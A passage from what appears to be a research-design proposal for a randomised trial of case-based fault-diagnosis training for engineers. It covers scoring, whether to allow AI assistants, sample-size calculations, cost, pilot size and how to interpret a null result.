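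Everyone should work with a copy of the same system and get the same results from the same checks. A language model's output varies, so the organisers would run the replays beforehand and store the results. Trained engineers might use terms from the course, such as "lost input", that reveal they took it, so an assistant should replace these with ordinary words before scoring. Two people who don't know who wrote each participant's answer would then score it with a written guide. With such a guide, van Sassen's two scorers agreed with a kappa of about 0.77.

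The organisers also have to decide whether to allow AI assistants. Allowing them would be realistic, but a strong assistant might solve so many cases that the training made no visible difference. Engineers could instead solve half of each kind of case alone and half with a machine's diagnosis that may be wrong. The two conditions would measure different skills, so the organisers should decide in advance which result is the main one.

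The figure of 128 engineers comes from a standard sample-size calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people. For half a standard deviation this gives 63, which a small correction raises to 64, so two groups need 128. If engineers solve about half of the eight near-transfer cases and r is 0.2, half a standard deviation is roughly one more case solved. A much smaller improvement would be hard to notice at work.

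The organisers may need more people in practice. If they assign whole teams of eight instead of individuals, and teammates' scores are even slightly correlated (at 0.05), each group needs about 87 people. Some people will also drop out. In van Sassen's experiment, fewer than half completed both sessions. At that rate, the organisers would have to invite about 270 engineers for 128 to finish.

### Cost, and what a null result would mean

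The engineers' time would be the largest expense. Four hours of training and four hours of testing for 128 people come to 1,024 hours, more than half a working year for one person. If each test case takes a day to build and check, 20 cases take four weeks. Scoring each of the 2,560 answers twice, at three minutes per scoring, takes another 256 hours. On these rough assumptions, the trial would be too large for most single companies, but a large AI developer, a government institute or several companies together could run it.

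Several changes could make the test cheaper. Computer science students cost less than working engineers, though a result for students might not apply to people with ten years' experience. Each participant could solve only half of the cases, with different people getting different halves. Each group's average would still cover all the causes, but would be noisier. A company that plans to train everyone could choose at random who goes first and test both groups before the second group starts training. It would have to give the second group some other training in the meantime to keep the comparison fair.

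A pilot with 20 people is worth running first to find cases that are too easy, too hard or ambiguous. It would be too small to show whether the training works. With ten people in each group, the groups would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for the pilot to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

If the full trial found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.35 standard deviations. On the assumptions above, this would rule out a gain of one case in eight but not one of half a case. The company could reasonably conclude that four hours of this training are not much better than four hours of reading summaries. The training may still have taught people something, because the summaries may have helped too.

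The organisers should first check for more ordinary explanations. If nearly everyone solved a case, or nearly no one did, it could not reveal a difference. If the trained engineers did badly even on the practice cases, the course may have been too short or badly taught, and the result is weak evidence about case training in general. Scores on the last practice cases would help the organisers tell whether people never learned the skill or lost it within the month.

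If the trained engineers improved on near transfer but not on far transfer, the result would match what Chamberland and colleagues found when they told students the answers, and the course would still be useful for a company's most common faults. But if the engineers also reported more faults in the systems that worked correctly, part of the gain might come from being quicker to blame familiar causes. The company would then need to add more cases without a fault to the course and test it again.
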